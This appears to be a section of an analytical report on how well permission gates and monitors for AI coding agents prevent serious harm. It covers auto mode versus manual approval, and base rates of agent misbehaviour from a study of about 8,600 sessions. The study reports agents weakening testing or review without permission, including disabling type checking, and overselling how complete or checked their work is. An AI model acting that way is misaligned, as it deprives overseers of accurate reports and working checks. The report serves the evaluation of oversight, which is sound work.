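Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using sessions from May and June 2026, when users still had to choose auto mode. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (a severity of 7 or more out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level tested.

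Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, but the added benefit depends on harm across all sessions. The invented cases below all match Anthropic's percentages. They use 100,000 sessions in each mode and include only harm in flagged sessions.

| | Flagged sessions | Sessions with serious harm | Harm compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 63 | – |
| Auto mode, flagged half as often | 500 | 12 | 81% lower |
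| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 1,000 | 24 | 62% lower |
| Auto mode, flagged 2.6 times as often | 2,625 | 63 | Equal |
| Auto mode, flagged five times as often | 5,000 | 120 | 90% higher |

Auto mode sessions might trigger more harmless flags because they run longer, or because the pipeline flags attempts that the gate blocked. In the second case, the lower percentage would reflect the gate's successful blocks. Anthropic published neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total in each mode, so readers can't tell which row applies or calculate a confidence interval. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, the 3.9-point difference would be well within statistical significance, but with 200 it would fall just short.

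Self-selection could produce the same gap. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and an engineer at Gusto does so by hand. Users may therefore choose manual approval for the work where mistakes are most serious. Suppose serious harm appears in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production and 1% of the others, in either mode. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions touched production, compared with 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4% even if the gate had no effect. Self-selection seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, because the type of work would have to differ this much between modes, but a smaller difference could account for part of it.

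Selection can also hide a benefit. People may turn on auto mode for long jobs that they don't intend to watch, and some of these people previously ran the agent with no checks. If this work is riskier, auto mode prevents more harm than the comparison suggests.

Counting only unrequested harm may also bias the comparison. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent sometimes asks the user for permission. If the user types "yes, delete them" and the deletion causes serious harm, a grader may count it as requested and leave it out. Under manual approval, the user would only have clicked a button, and the grader might count the same deletion as unrequested. Reporting all serious harm, requested or not, would remove this difference.

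The flagged sessions complement Anthropic's tester study because they contain real work, while self-selection could not affect the testers' results. Both comparisons favour auto mode and they have different weaknesses, so it is more likely than not that auto mode prevents more serious harm than typical manual approval. The size of the advantage in real use is unknown.

### Base rates from 8,600 coding sessions

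Zhang's study of real coding sessions, published by the research organisation Transluce, is one of the few sources on how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. It combines a public dataset, SWE-chat, with Transluce's own agent traffic. It measures monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens testing or review without permission, and overselling, in which an agent makes its work look more complete or better checked than it is.

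| Behaviour and dataset | Sessions | Severe cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 4,990 | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce | 3,671 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% | 34.7% |
| Overselling, Transluce | 3,627 | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Zhang counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. Claude Opus 5 judged the records, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it. The judge had to treat unclear cases as not severe, so the severe rates are probably too low rather than too high.

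The two datasets differ too much for a single base rate to describe coding agents. The earlier estimate of one dangerous action in 10,000 used the 2% rate from SWE-chat alone. Across both datasets, about 1.1% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion, which is one action in 18,000 if each session has 200 actions. At that rate, auto mode's full gate would make about 88 false holds per catch, compared with 48 under the earlier estimate.

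One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half the total. Without those cases, the SWE-chat rate would be about 1.1%. Zhang suggests that this user's sessions may stand out because they contained explicit code review rules for the agent to evade. Many other sessions required no review, so a rate per session understates how often agents evade a check when there is one.

These rates also can't be used directly in the formula for added benefit. The sessions ran with whatever prompts and rules their users had set, so the rates describe the behaviour that remained under that oversight. Nearly 80% of the SWE-chat sessions in the evasion analysis used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may behave differently. Even a perfect gate at the sandbox boundary would miss part of this behaviour. In one session, the agent edited the project's files to disable type checking, an automatic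 check for certain errors, across two folders. Codex's sandbox would ordinarily allow such edits without review.

### What a report must state

Readers can calculate the added benefit only if the developer names the baseline and gives six quantities, all for the same period and the same versions of the agent and the gate. The developer must also give the counts behind each rate and include in the total any harm or delay the oversight itself causes. For a monitor that reads records afterwards, the catch rate must cover every step up to a human response, and the developer must also report the delay and the share of harm that people could still undo. The table shows how much of this information the figures for the two gates provide.

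| Quantity | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per task under the baseline | Not given | Given only as a share of flagged sessions |
| Share of harmful actions the gate sees | Unknown (7.2% of all actions) | 64% in AmPermBench, an outside test |
| Catch rate, with the source of the cases | 90.3% and 99.3%, synthetic | 83% on 52 real actions, 89% on planted commands |
| False-hold rate, with the source of the labels | At most about 0.9%, judged by users' approvals | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls |
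| What happens after a hold | Agent finds an acceptable solution in over half of cases | Agent "usually" finds a safer way or asks the user |
| Severity of each type of harm | Not given | A scale from 0 to 10, without costs |
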